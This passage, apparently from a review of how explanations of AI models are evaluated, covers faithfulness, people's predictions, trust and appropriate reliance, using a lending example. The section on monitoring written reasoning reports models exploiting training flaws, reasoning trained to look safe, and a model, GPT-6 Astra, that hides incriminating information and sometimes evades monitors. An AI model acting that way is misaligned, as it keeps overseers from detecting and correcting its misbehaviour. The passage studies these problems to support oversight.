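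Karvonen and colleagues also tried to avoid artificial cases. Their system looks for odd behaviour in responses to real users' prompts and changes the prompts to find the cause. In one case, the model Gemma 3 misdescribed the range of a code function in 26 of 30 attempts. After the system renamed the function's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred once in 30 attempts, which showed that the original names had caused it. Researchers can judge an explanation against causes confirmed by experiments like this.

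The researchers used such cases to train models to explain themselves. The trained explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones with specific claims that were often false. Success with planted hints is also a poor guide to how well a training method works more generally. Karvonen and colleagues cite earlier work in which a method improved results by 35 percentage points on hints but by only 2 on more general questions.

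Simulatability covers more of a model's behaviour than the hint test, and it is directly useful because people want explanations partly to predict what a model will do. But it cannot show that an explanation describes the model's computation. "She has a steady income" may predict most of a lending model's decisions even if the model relies on job titles that go with steady incomes. The result also depends on which changed inputs the tester chooses. A loan officer who can run the model can check the claim directly by deleting the steady income from the application and running it again.

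### Comparing the text with internal activity

Researchers can also compare a model's explanation with its activations, the numbers that the network computes internally as it processes text. A common tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict something about the model's behaviour from these numbers.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, used probes on models that decide whether to call an external tool, such as a search engine. In some cases the probe could predict the decision before the model had written any reasoning. The request itself might have made the decision obvious, so the researchers also pushed the model's activations towards the opposite decision. This reversed between 7 and 79 per cent of decisions, depending on the model and the test, and the reasoning often justified the new decision. Scalena and colleagues trained probes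 that could usually detect from the activations whether a model had settled on its final answer, even while the text still expressed doubt.

These findings show that a model can write out its deliberation after it has made a decision, but they do not make activations a reliable check on every explanation. Karvonen and colleagues gave a strong language model three tools for reading activations, one of which describes them in plain English. None of the tools helped it predict which changes to a prompt would alter the behaviour any better than it could by reading the conversation alone. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour but almost never connected them. In earlier studies, the same kinds of tools had helped uncover behaviour that researchers had deliberately trained into a model, which seems to leave more obvious traces.

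### Faithful accounts and useful warnings

Written reasoning can be useful for some purposes even if it is incomplete. A monitor is a system that reads the reasoning and flags signs of a particular problem, and monitorability is how reliably it can do this. If the lender's model writes that the applicant's surname sounds foreign and then refuses her, a monitor can flag the case even if the other steps misdescribe how the model reached its decision. But a monitor can miss a problem if the reasoning omits the one fact that would reveal it, even if everything the reasoning mentions is accurate.

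Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why monitoring can work. First, models may need to write out their steps on hard tasks. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, information passes through the layers in one direction for each piece of text. Results from the late layers can reach the early ones only through the text the model writes, so a long enough chain of dependent steps must pass through that text, which people can read by default. Second, models tend to reason in writing even when the task doesn't require it. Models that exploited flaws in their training tasks or followed malicious instructions have often written that they were doing so.

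The results of Lanham and colleagues partly support the first reason. Written reasoning raised accuracy from 28 to 43 per cent on the algebra problems, where the answers also depended most on the text. On a set of logic questions, however, it raised accuracy by only about one point, yet the answers depended on the text more than they did in any other task except algebra. A model's answers can therefore depend on written steps even when the task hardly requires them. A task that one model can solve only in writing may also be easy for a later model to solve internally. Korbak and colleagues expect fewer tasks to require written steps as models improve, and accept that even a necessary text might contain only the harmless part of the reasoning.

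Korbak and colleagues warn that training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. Rewarding only correct answers may let the reasoning drift away from readable English, while rewarding reasoning that looks good may teach the model to write reasoning that looks good without being informative. Showing users the full reasoning would let them report problems, but it would also pressure developers to train the model to write reasoning that looks safe. Korbak and colleagues make no recommendation on whether to show it.

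Early measurements of monitorability were encouraging. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had a language model rate whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether it contained everything needed to reach the same answer. Several leading models scored highly on difficult problems. This shows that a reader could reach the answer from the text, but not that the model reached it that way. Emmons and colleagues also stress that they measured default behaviour, not attempts to evade a monitor.

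OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. It could sometimes evade monitors when testers pushed it to. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden in apparently unrelated text, and suggested that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning. This fits the argument that models have to write out their steps on hard tasks, but failing to find hidden reasoning is weaker evidence than a test that could rule it out.

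OpenAI adds that the evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. But a model may misbehave less often and still leave fewer signs when it does. The detailed report on the model uses stronger language than the overview. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the report as describing a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, with significantly lower scores across most lengths of output. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, the decrease appeared in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the report gives results both with and without an incentive to evade.

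Changes in model design could weaken the argument from hard tasks. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a looped transformer, which sends information through the same layers repeatedly, so it can do more steps before it writes anything. The experts it cites worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until models no longer write out their reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an industry-wide standard on monitorability. Such a standard would have to specify what to measure, because existing scores are not comparable. Emmons and colleagues measure whether a reader could reach the answer from the text, while OpenAI measures whether the text reveals misbehaviour.

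## Understandability: whether a person can predict the model

A faithful explanation is useful only if its reader understands it. People often misjudge how well they understand something, so researchers test them by asking them to predict the model's output for other inputs. Someone who can do this has learned something about how the model behaves.

### What "transparent" can mean

Lipton distinguishes three kinds of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can take an input and work through every calculation to the output in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. It is algorithmically transparent if people understand how its training works. For example, mathematicians can prove that training a linear model leads to a single solution, but they cannot prove this for deep neural networks. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*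 (2026) instead uses "algorithmic transparency" for models whose calculation from input to output people can inspect.

Lipton suggests measuring simulatability either by the size of the model or by the work needed for one output. A lender's decision tree that asks each applicant ten yes/no questions can contain 1,023 questions in total. A refused applicant can follow his own ten in a minute, but a regulator who wants to know how the lender treats everyone has to read all 1,023. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* limits the depth of its trees to keep them simulatable. This reduces both the size of the model and the work per output, but it does not show that readers can predict the outputs.

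A model that is transparent to an expert can still be opaque to a loan applicant. A proof that training has one solution may reassure the lender's statistician, but it doesn't explain why the lender refused the applicant. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the experts who understand a model best are in a poor position to judge which explanations help lay users. The alternative is to test explanations on those users.

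*Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) did this with a survey about mathematical formulas. The survey used multiple-choice questions about a formula's output to measure simulatability, and questions about how the formula behaves when one variable changes within a given range to measure decomposability. For the loan model, the questions might be "What score does someone with a steady income and arrears receive?" and "Does a clean record add the same amount for everyone?"

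### Short, contrastive and in familiar terms

Short explanations should make such questions easier to answer. Miller's review of philosophy and psychology finds that people rarely expect the complete cause of an event and usually settle on one or two causes. The usual measure of brevity is the number of features or rules in the explanation. *Towards a Comprehensive Human-Centred Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI* (Donoso-Guzmán, Ooge and colleagues, 2023) adds that the user's effort also depends on whether an explanation covers many cases or only one. An officer who reads a different one-line explanation for each of fifty cases has more to remember than one who reads a single page of rules covering them all.

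An explanation should also fit the comparison the person has in mind. According to Miller, people ask why something happened instead of something else, which he calls the foil. Suppose an applicant with a steady income who is in arrears scores 0.5. If he asks why he scored lower than his neighbour, who has an income, no arrears and a score of 0.9, the answer is his arrears. If he asks why he scored higher than his brother, who has arrears, no income and a score of 0.2, the answer is his income. He cannot tell from a list of feature contributions to his score which of these questions it answers.

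*Explainable AI* (2017) cites the philosopher Peter Lipton for the view that contrastive questions are often easier to answer, because one only has to know how the two cases differ. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports the philosopher Ruben's objection that traditional theories of explanation can also deal with contrasts. This objection is about theory and doesn't change the practical advice. The heatmaps that looked the same for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" would not help anyone trying to learn why the network chose one label over the other.

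Readers also have to understand the features. Lipton notes that anonymous or heavily processed inputs make a model less decomposable, even if the model is otherwise simple. Even when readers know what a feature is, they may misread its weight. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. If vulnerable people get vaccinated more often and the model lacks those features, vaccination can appear to raise the risk.

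Miller also finds that statistical explanations do not satisfy people unless they include an underlying cause. When a model has learned a correlation, an explanation that adds a plausible cause would therefore be more satisfying but less faithful to the model.

### Choosing among counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation is usually short and contrastive, but a model typically allows many of them. Researchers commonly ask for one that stays close to the person's actual data, changes few features, describes a realistic person and involves only changes the person can make. These requirements fit into one search. For an applicant with data x, the lender looks for altered data x′ that the model would approve, that the applicant could achieve, and that minimise

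a · Σ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|/sᵢ + b · k/M + c · r(x′).

The sum measures closeness, and sᵢ, the typical spread of feature i, makes pounds and years comparable. Of the M features, k are changed. The last term, r(x′), is the distance to the nearest real applicant whom the model rightly approved. The lender chooses the weights a, b and c.

Published versions differ in the details. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) also uses k/M, but measures closeness by the angle between the two sets of data. The distance to a real case comes from *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (2019), where it is meant to rule out advice such as telling a refused customer to earn a negative amount of money.

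Suppose a lender refuses a £12,000 loan to a 20-year-old who earns £30,000 and has been in his job for two years. Each row of the table describes a change that would have led to approval. The spreads are £10,000 for income, £5,000 for the loan, and ten years for both age and time in the job. All weights are 1. The lender's program rules out changes to age but does not check combinations of features.

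| Change | Closeness | Share of features changed | Distance to a real case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income of £36,000 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.85 |
| Income of £32,000 and loan of £11,000 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Six years in the job | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 1.05 |
| Age of 23 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0 | Ruled out |

The program recommends the higher income. Six years in the job would be a smaller change, but he would have had to start at 14, and the nearest real applicant is 24. Being 23 is realistic, but he can't change his age. *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) points out that any achievable change is realistic, but this row shows that a realistic change can be impossible for him to make.

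The recommendation depends on the weights. If the lender halves b, the smaller raise combined with a smaller loan wins, 0.65 to 0.725. Counting changes is also crude. *NICE* (2021) observes that a raise of $200 and a raise of $10,000 both count as one. Methods also disagree on what "few changes" means. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) separates methods that leave out every unnecessary change from methods that look for the smallest possible number. The combination in the table contains no unnecessary change if neither part is enough alone, but the higher income gets the same result with one change.

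*CountARFactuals* (2024) describes a search that treats the requirements as separate goals instead of giving them fixed weights. It favours a candidate if every alternative is worse on at least one goal. The higher income and the combination would both remain, so the applicant could choose between them. The impossible job history would also remain unless the lender ruled it out.

A counterfactual that does well on all these measures can still be bad advice. Wachter and colleagues define a counterfactual as a statement in which all other variables stay constant. But if the applicant gets his £36,000 by changing employers, his time in the job drops to zero and the model may refuse him again. Wachter and colleagues therefore suggest calculating changes in income and career together. *NICE* adds that a counterfactual close to the original case may stop working when the lender updates its model.

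### Testing people's predictions

Hardly any of this shows whether readers learn to predict the model. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested that with two kinds of simulation task. In the forward task, participants study 16 examples with the model's outputs and then predict its outputs for new cases. They then study the same examples with explanations and predict the new cases again. In the counterfactual task, which resembles the one Mayne and colleagues gave to language models, participants predict the model's output for an altered case before and after seeing an explanation of the original.

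The main danger in testing this is that an explanation reveals the output participants are supposed to predict. LIME displays the model's predicted probability, so anyone who sees its explanation of a test case can read off the output. Three earlier studies had used the same cases for explanation and prediction. Hase and Bansal explained only other cases, or the unaltered version of a test case. They included equal numbers of correct and incorrect model outputs, so that participants could not succeed just by working out the correct answer. Half of the altered cases kept their original output. Participants had to answer every item, so a method could not score well by explaining only a few cases.

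*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) mentions an experiment without this separation, in which people predicted outputs from the explanations alone and found some kinds of explanation useful. This result shows that an explanation reveals the output it explains, but not that the reader could predict the model's other outputs.

Hase and Bansal collected 2,166 predictions from students who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. One model judged whether film reviews were positive, and another predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Besides LIME, the researchers tested four methods:

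- Anchor gives a rule under which the model almost always produces the same output.
- The prototype method shows the most similar stored case.
- The decision boundary method changes the input step by step until the output changes.
- The composite method combines the others.

The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after participants saw the explanations. The columns for each kind of data combine both tasks, and the columns for each task combine both kinds of data.

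| Method | Film reviews | Income data | Forward task | Counterfactual task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of the 20 comparisons, LIME on income data and prototypes in the counterfactual task, were statistically significant. Even these are uncertain, because we would expect about one such result by chance. No group repeated the test without explanations, so some of the gains may come from seeing the material a second time. But most margins of error were around 8 to 11 points, so the study could easily have missed a useful effect.

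A true explanation may not help a person predict the model. In one case, the model rated a review as positive, and Anchor gave the word "bittersweet" as the condition for that output. The review was then altered, with "teary" replacing "bittersweet" and some other words changed. Anchor's rule covers only reviews that contain "bittersweet", so it couldn't help people predict the output for the altered review. Across all methods, only 7 of 13 answers were correct.

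### Seeing the model and noticing its mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether showing people the model itself works better. In four experiments, about 3,800 people estimated the prices of flats in New York with the help of a linear model, which multiplied each feature by a fixed number and added up the results. One version used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and another used eight features. Some participants saw these fixed numbers and others did not. Both versions gave the same rounded predictions for almost every flat, so differences between the groups came from how the model was presented.

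In the first two experiments, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves. People who saw the two-feature model's numbers guessed its predictions best, and those who saw all eight numbers guessed worst, behind even those who saw none. The number of features may not be the only reason. The researchers suspect that people were also confused because the larger model lowered its predicted price for each additional room, to correct for the overlap with bedrooms.

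Seeing the numbers made people worse at noticing a serious mistake. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, whatever the number of bedrooms, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom, three-bathroom flat. Participants who could see this rule stayed closer to the inflated price than those who could not. The result was the same when the researchers scaled the prices down to typical American levels.

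The effect disappeared in the third experiment, where participants estimated all the prices before they saw the model. The researchers suspected that the numbers distracted people from the flat's odd layout. In the fourth experiment, they warned some participants about the layout. The effect returned among participants who got no warning, but among those who did, results did not differ significantly between visible and hidden numbers.

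In the first two experiments, predicting the model well may have made people worse at correcting it. People who could not see the numbers apparently assumed that the model would allow for the strange layout. Their guesses at its prediction were too low, which may have pulled their own estimates towards a more sensible price. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the fourth experiment did not ask for such guesses. The results still show that a person can be good at predicting a model but bad at correcting it. The visible numbers did help the researchers, who used them to work out which flats the model would overprice.

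These experiments used lay participants and one simple model. Whether explanations lead to better decisions in general is a question for other studies.

### Feeling that one has understood

Hase and Bansal also asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output. LIME received the highest average rating for film reviews, 4.78, but raised accuracy by only about one point. Higher ratings did not reliably go with better predictions. On film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 corresponded to a change in accuracy of anywhere from −2.9 to +5.2 points.

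*Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (John-Mathews, 2021) compared how well people felt they understood with how well they did on a test, in a preliminary study of 400 people in France. Participants imagined that a bank's algorithm had refused them a loan of €1,500 over 26 months. One group received no explanation. A second saw the full points table of a readable model, which gave them 201 points when they needed more than 210. The others saw explanations of a neural network, either a chart of Shapley values or two counterfactuals. Participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7 and then answered two questions on each topic. The table shows the average rating, followed by the average number of correct answers.

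| Explanation | Understands the algorithm | Can change the outcome | Can predict other cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.06 / 1.06 | 3.97 / 0.49 | 3.93 / 0.78 |
| Points table | 4.90 / 1.36 | 4.84 / 1.36 | 5.02 / 1.22 |
| Shapley chart | 4.45 / 1.52 | 4.46 / 0.55 | 4.31 / 0.80 |
| Counterfactuals | 3.98 / 1.16 | 4.86 / 1.05 | 4.36 / 0.56 |

The points table made people feel they understood the algorithm best, but people with the Shapley chart gave more correct answers about it. John-Mathews compared each group only with the group that had no explanation, so this reversal may be due to chance. The questions also favoured the chart. Participants had to say whether the instalment rate and the years of employment had counted for or against the applicant, which the chart showed in green and red, while readers of the points table had to compare several rows to find out.

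The middle column is stronger evidence of a false sense of understanding. The Shapley chart made people more confident that they could change the outcome, but they were hardly better at it than people who got no explanation. A chart of contributions does not show what would happen at other values, and one correct answer was surprising: asking for a larger loan improved the applicant's chances. The counterfactuals showed this directly. But people who read them were worse at predicting the effects of other features than people who got no explanation, perhaps because the counterfactuals mentioned only the loan's amount and duration.

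John-Mathews concludes that practitioners should prefer readable models where possible. His points table did well on all the tests, but it had only six features and listed the points for every answer to the prediction questions. A longer table may not do as well, given the results of the experiments on flat prices, where eight numbers were visible.

Psychologists call a similar effect the illusion of explanatory depth. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published experiments in which people rated how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, then tried to write out how the devices worked. Afterwards, they rated their understanding lower. John-Mathews collected his ratings of understanding before the test questions, when participants had not yet had to use what they thought they knew.

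## Trust: from believing the system to relying on it appropriately

People who feel they understand a system may also trust it more, and developers often give increased trust as a reason for explaining a model. But an explanation of a bad model should lower trust, so "increases trust" is a poor requirement. Suppose a lender tries an explanation method on two models, one that predicts repayment well and one that guesses. Loan officers who see only the scores can't tell the models apart and rate their trust in each at 5 out of 7. After seeing explanations, they rate the good model at 6 and the bad one at 3. Average trust has fallen from 5 to 4.5, so the method fails the requirement even though it helped the officers tell the models apart, while a method that raised both ratings to 6 would pass.

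Jacovi and colleagues therefore restate the goal of an explanation as making a system more trustworthy, raising people's trust in a trustworthy system, or raising their distrust of an untrustworthy one.

### Warranted trust

In this account, trust always concerns a contract, meaning something the person expects the system to do, such as predicting repayment or keeping data private. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract, and trust is warranted if this ability causes the trust.

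Even the contract "the model is correct" can hold for some kinds of cases and not others. Jacovi and colleagues describe a model that is no more accurate than a coin toss overall but does better on some kinds of cases than on others. For example, a model might be right about 90 per cent of salaried applicants and 10 per cent of self-employed ones. If the two groups are equally large, its overall accuracy is 50 per cent. An officer who learns of this pattern from an explanation knows when to rely on the model. She can follow its advice for salaried applicants and do the opposite for the self-employed, which makes her right 90 per cent of the time even though the model is no more accurate than before.

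Warranted trust can come from a system's results or from its reasoning. Trust in results depends on whether the test cases resemble the cases the system will be used on later. Explanations mainly contribute to trust in reasoning, which requires that a person understands how the system actually reaches its outputs and that this matches her idea of good reasoning. Even a faithful explanation may not help if the reader lacks the expertise to judge it. A layperson can follow every step of a small decision tree for a medical diagnosis without knowing whether the steps make medical sense.

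### Testing whether trust is warranted

A trust rating cannot show what caused the trust, so Jacovi and colleagues propose a test. Researchers measure people's trust, change the system's real ability, and measure trust again. They might damage the model, improve its predictions or replace it with one that is always right. The more trust changes with the system's ability, the more of it is warranted. In the invented test of two models, the officers rated the models 3 points apart when they had explanations and the same when they did not.

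The change must affect the property that the contract covers. To find out whether officers' trust in a model's fairness is warranted, the lender would need a second version that is equally accurate overall but treats women worse. Making the model less accurate would test the officers' trust in its accuracy instead.

Some experiments have used parts of this design. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019) varied a model's stated accuracy and the accuracy people observed. It measured how much people said they trusted the model and how often they changed their predictions to match the model's. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) reports that both kinds of accuracy affected trust in that experiment. This shows that trust can respond to a model's performance when people have information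 about it, but not that explanations provide that information.

In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) asked participants to use an image classifier and estimate its accuracy. When its explanations made little sense to people, participants significantly underestimated the accuracy, regardless of what they had observed. Some loss of trust might still have been reasonable, because a model that recognises objects for strange reasons may fail on new pictures, like the medical model that relied on patients' ID numbers. But if the strangeness came from the explanation method rather than the model, the loss of trust would be unwarranted.

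### Reported trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, which distinguishes it from reliance, a behaviour. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) defines trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, and reliance as acting on that party's advice. Either can occur without the other. An officer with fifty applications to process may follow a score she distrusts, and another may trust the model but overrule it whenever she has a strong opinion of her own.

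In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's answers to a trust questionnaire correlated at 0.425 with their tendency to follow the AI's advice, so reported trust accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in how far they followed it. Participants who used the underlying evidence more tended to report less trust, although this link was fairly weak. One of them explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Under a requirement to increase trust, this person's attitude would be a failure, even though a lender would want an officer with doubts to check.

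Most research on explanations and trust nevertheless uses questionnaires. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, statistically combined the results of 90 studies (a meta-analysis) and found a correlation of about 0.20 between a system's explainability and people's trust in it. Their abstract calls this "moderate", but it is weak by the scale in their own text. A correlation of 0.20 means that explainability accounts for about 4 per cent of the differences in trust.

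Results also vary widely between studies, and Atf and Lewis estimate that 78 per cent of this variation reflects real differences rather than chance. Judging by the spread they report, a new study could plausibly find a correlation anywhere from about 0 to 0.4. A lender therefore can't infer from the average correlation that a particular explanation would increase its officers' trust.

Even a strong correlation would not show that explanations help. The meta-analysis does not separate good systems from bad ones, so an explanation that made people trust a useless model would raise the average as much as one that made them trust a good model. Sixty of the 90 studies measured trust with surveys, and the others used methods such as interviews and observation. These methods record how people feel about a system, but usually not whether they follow its advice in the right cases.

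Ahn and colleagues measured behaviour instead. Their 1,511 participants estimated how likely speed-dating couples were to want a second date, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. Some also saw which features mattered to the model, either in general or for that couple, and some learned after each answer what the couple had decided. The researchers calculated the weight of advice, which is the change in a person's estimate divided by the gap between their first estimate and the AI's. If a loan officer first puts an applicant's chance of repayment at 60 per cent, sees a prediction of 80 and settles on 70, the weight is (70 − 60)/(80 − 60) = 0.5.

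Neither kind of explanation reliably increased the weight of advice. Learning the outcomes did, but people's estimates did not improve to the same degree. Some participants moved past the AI's estimate (a weight above 1), and others moved away from it (a weight below 0). Participants were especially likely to go against the AI after following it and finding that their own first estimate had been better. Ahn and colleagues call the weight of advice "behavioural trust", but it measures reliance. It also doesn't depend on whether the advice is right, so a high weight is not necessarily good.

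### Explanations without content

If explanations increase trust, their content may not be the reason. In a study by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, a researcher asked people at a library photocopier to let them go first. When the researcher had only a few copies to make, 60 per cent of people agreed if given no reason, and 94 per cent agreed if the researcher claimed to be in a rush. An empty reason, "because I have to make copies", worked almost as well, at 93 per cent.

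In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tried the same idea with a diet app. They asked 30 people to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. For lunch, the app recommended a salad and offered two alternatives. Ten participants received no explanations, and ten received real ones, which described how the app calculated calories and nutritional values and how certain it was. The other ten received explanations with almost no content, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

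Only two of the ten people without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine in the group with empty explanations and ten in the group with real ones. Eight people in the group with empty explanations said these had made the algorithm more understandable. Behaviour changed as well. Nobody without explanations chose the salad, but four people in each of the other groups did.

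The groups were small and all the participants had a background in IT, so Eiband and colleagues describe their results without testing them statistically. A difference as large as that between none and four out of ten would arise by chance about 9 per cent of the time. The supposedly empty explanation for lunch also told people that they would get the best result with the recommended meal. Those who chose the salad may have believed this claim instead of responding to the mere form of an explanation. The salad was also not clearly a mistake, since the mother was willing to eat it if the alternatives would affect her weight loss too much.

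In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues found that a false explanation doesn't always win trust. They asked people whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest and gave some of them "bogus" explanations, which were plausible but did not match how the AI had reached its prediction. These people were less likely to follow the AI than those who received no explanation, and participants tended to stick to their own intuition. One possible reason is that a bogus explanation gives people something to disagree with, whereas an empty one such as "the algorithm needs it" does not. Eiband and colleagues recommend comparing real explanations with empty ones as well as with none, since only the comparison with empty ones shows whether the content matters.

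### Eight possible outcomes

Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. In *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods*, Löfström, Hammar and Johansson (2022) found that this, often called "appropriate trust", was among the most widely accepted criteria in earlier surveys. None of those surveys specified how much was enough.

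A person can follow advice about as often as it is right and still rely on it inappropriately. Suppose a model gives the right advice on 80 of 100 applications and an officer follows it 80 times. All her decisions are right if the 20 cases in which she overrules the model are the ones where it is wrong, but only 60 are right if the model is correct in those 20 cases. Researchers have to examine individual cases to distinguish these situations.

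Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that did this. In most of them, the person made a decision, saw the AI's advice and then made a final decision. Each of the three can be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. Researchers classify them in three ways:

| First decision | Advice | Final decision | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
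|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
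| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

The traditional view ignores the first decision, so it counts the last row as appropriate reliance, although an officer who already had the right answer may not have relied on the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) makes this objection to every case where the first decision and the advice agree.

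*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) introduced the appropriateness view, which avoids the problem by counting only cases where either the person or the AI, but not both, was right at first. In a yes/no decision, these are all the cases where they disagree. With three or more options, they can also disagree when both are wrong, and the view leaves those cases out.

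The dominance view keeps all eight combinations because it is meant to show how strongly the technology influences people, for better or worse. In this view, "over-reliance" means switching to the AI's advice, even if the advice is right. An officer who corrects a mistake thanks to the AI therefore shows "beneficial over-reliance", whereas in the other two views she relied on the AI correctly. Ten of the 22 experiments used the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view, so a reported rate of over-reliance is hard to interpret without its definition.

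### Correcting oneself and resisting bad advice

The appropriateness view leads to two measures, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) writes in nearly this form:

- Relative AI reliance: RAIR = correct AI reliance / (correct AI reliance + incorrect self-reliance)
- Relative self-reliance: RSR = correct self-reliance / (correct self-reliance + incorrect AI reliance)

RAIR is the share of a person's mistakes that she corrects when the AI's advice is right. RSR is the share of her right decisions that she keeps when the advice is wrong. Both range from 0 to 1, and an ideal user would score 1 on each.

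Suppose an officer disagrees with the AI about 30 applications. The AI is right about 20 of them, and she is right about the other 10. Without an explanation, she corrects 10 of her 20 mistakes and keeps 8 of her 10 right decisions. With an explanation, she corrects 16 mistakes but keeps only 4 right decisions. The last column shows an officer who always follows the AI.

| | Without explanation | With explanation | Always follows the AI |
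|---|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 10/20 = 0.5 | 16/20 = 0.8 | 20/20 = 1 |
| RSR | 8/10 = 0.8 | 4/10 = 0.4 | 0/10 = 0 |
| Switches to the advice | 12 of 30 | 22 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Right final decisions | 18 of 30 | 20 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

The explanation improves the officer's accuracy, raising her right decisions from 18 to 20, but she has become much worse at resisting bad advice. She does no better than someone who follows the AI without looking at the application. She has also become worse at telling good advice from bad. Without the explanation, she switched in 50 per cent of the cases where the advice was right and 20 per cent of those where it was wrong, a gap of 30 percentage points. With the explanation, the figures are 80 and 60 per cent, a gap of 20 points. She makes more right decisions only because she follows the AI more often and it is right in most of these cases.

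That gain would disappear with a worse model. If the officer behaved the same way but the AI were right in only 10 of the 30 disagreements, she would make 21 right decisions without the explanation (5 + 16) and 16 with it (8 + 8). At these rates, the explanation improves accuracy only if the AI is right in more than four in seven disagreements. Accuracy also gives all mistakes equal weight, while a lender may lose more from a bad loan than from turning away a good customer.

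Real experiments have found similar trade-offs. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations with examples led to a higher RAIR than explanations with only features, but a lower RSR than no explanation. The estimates are imprecise, with the fall in RSR between 1 and 25 per cent. According to the review *Explain To Decide* (2023), explanations in an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues affected RAIR but had no significant effect on RSR.

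*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But their effect on how often people followed advice was not measurably different when the advice was right than when it was wrong. Participants overruled wrong advice in 40.0 per cent of cases without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

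*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) argues that the usual definition of appropriate reliance lacks a statistical basis and can lead to contradictions. In the invented example, if an officer cannot tell good advice from bad but knows that the AI is right in 20 of 30 disagreements, she does best to follow it every time. Her RSR would then be 0, even though she had made the best use of what she knew. The paper therefore separates how often people follow advice from how well they tell cases apart, and compares their results with those of a rational person facing the same task. This would show the lender whether its officers need to follow the AI more or less often, or need better information about individual applicants.

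Neither RAIR nor RSR accounts for whether the explanation is correct. Raees and Papangelis describe an extension by Morrison and colleagues that does, since correct advice can come with a wrong explanation, or the reverse. All these measures require a known right answer. Experimenters can choose past cases whose outcomes they know, but a lender usually learns only whether the applicants it approved repay their loans, so it cannot calculate RAIR or RSR for those it refused.

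## Bias detection: whether explanations reveal what a model should not use

Researchers measure appropriate reliance by comparing decisions with the correct answers, but a model can be right about most applicants and still use something it should not. People use "bias" to mean at least three different faults, and detecting each one requires different information.

### Three faults called bias

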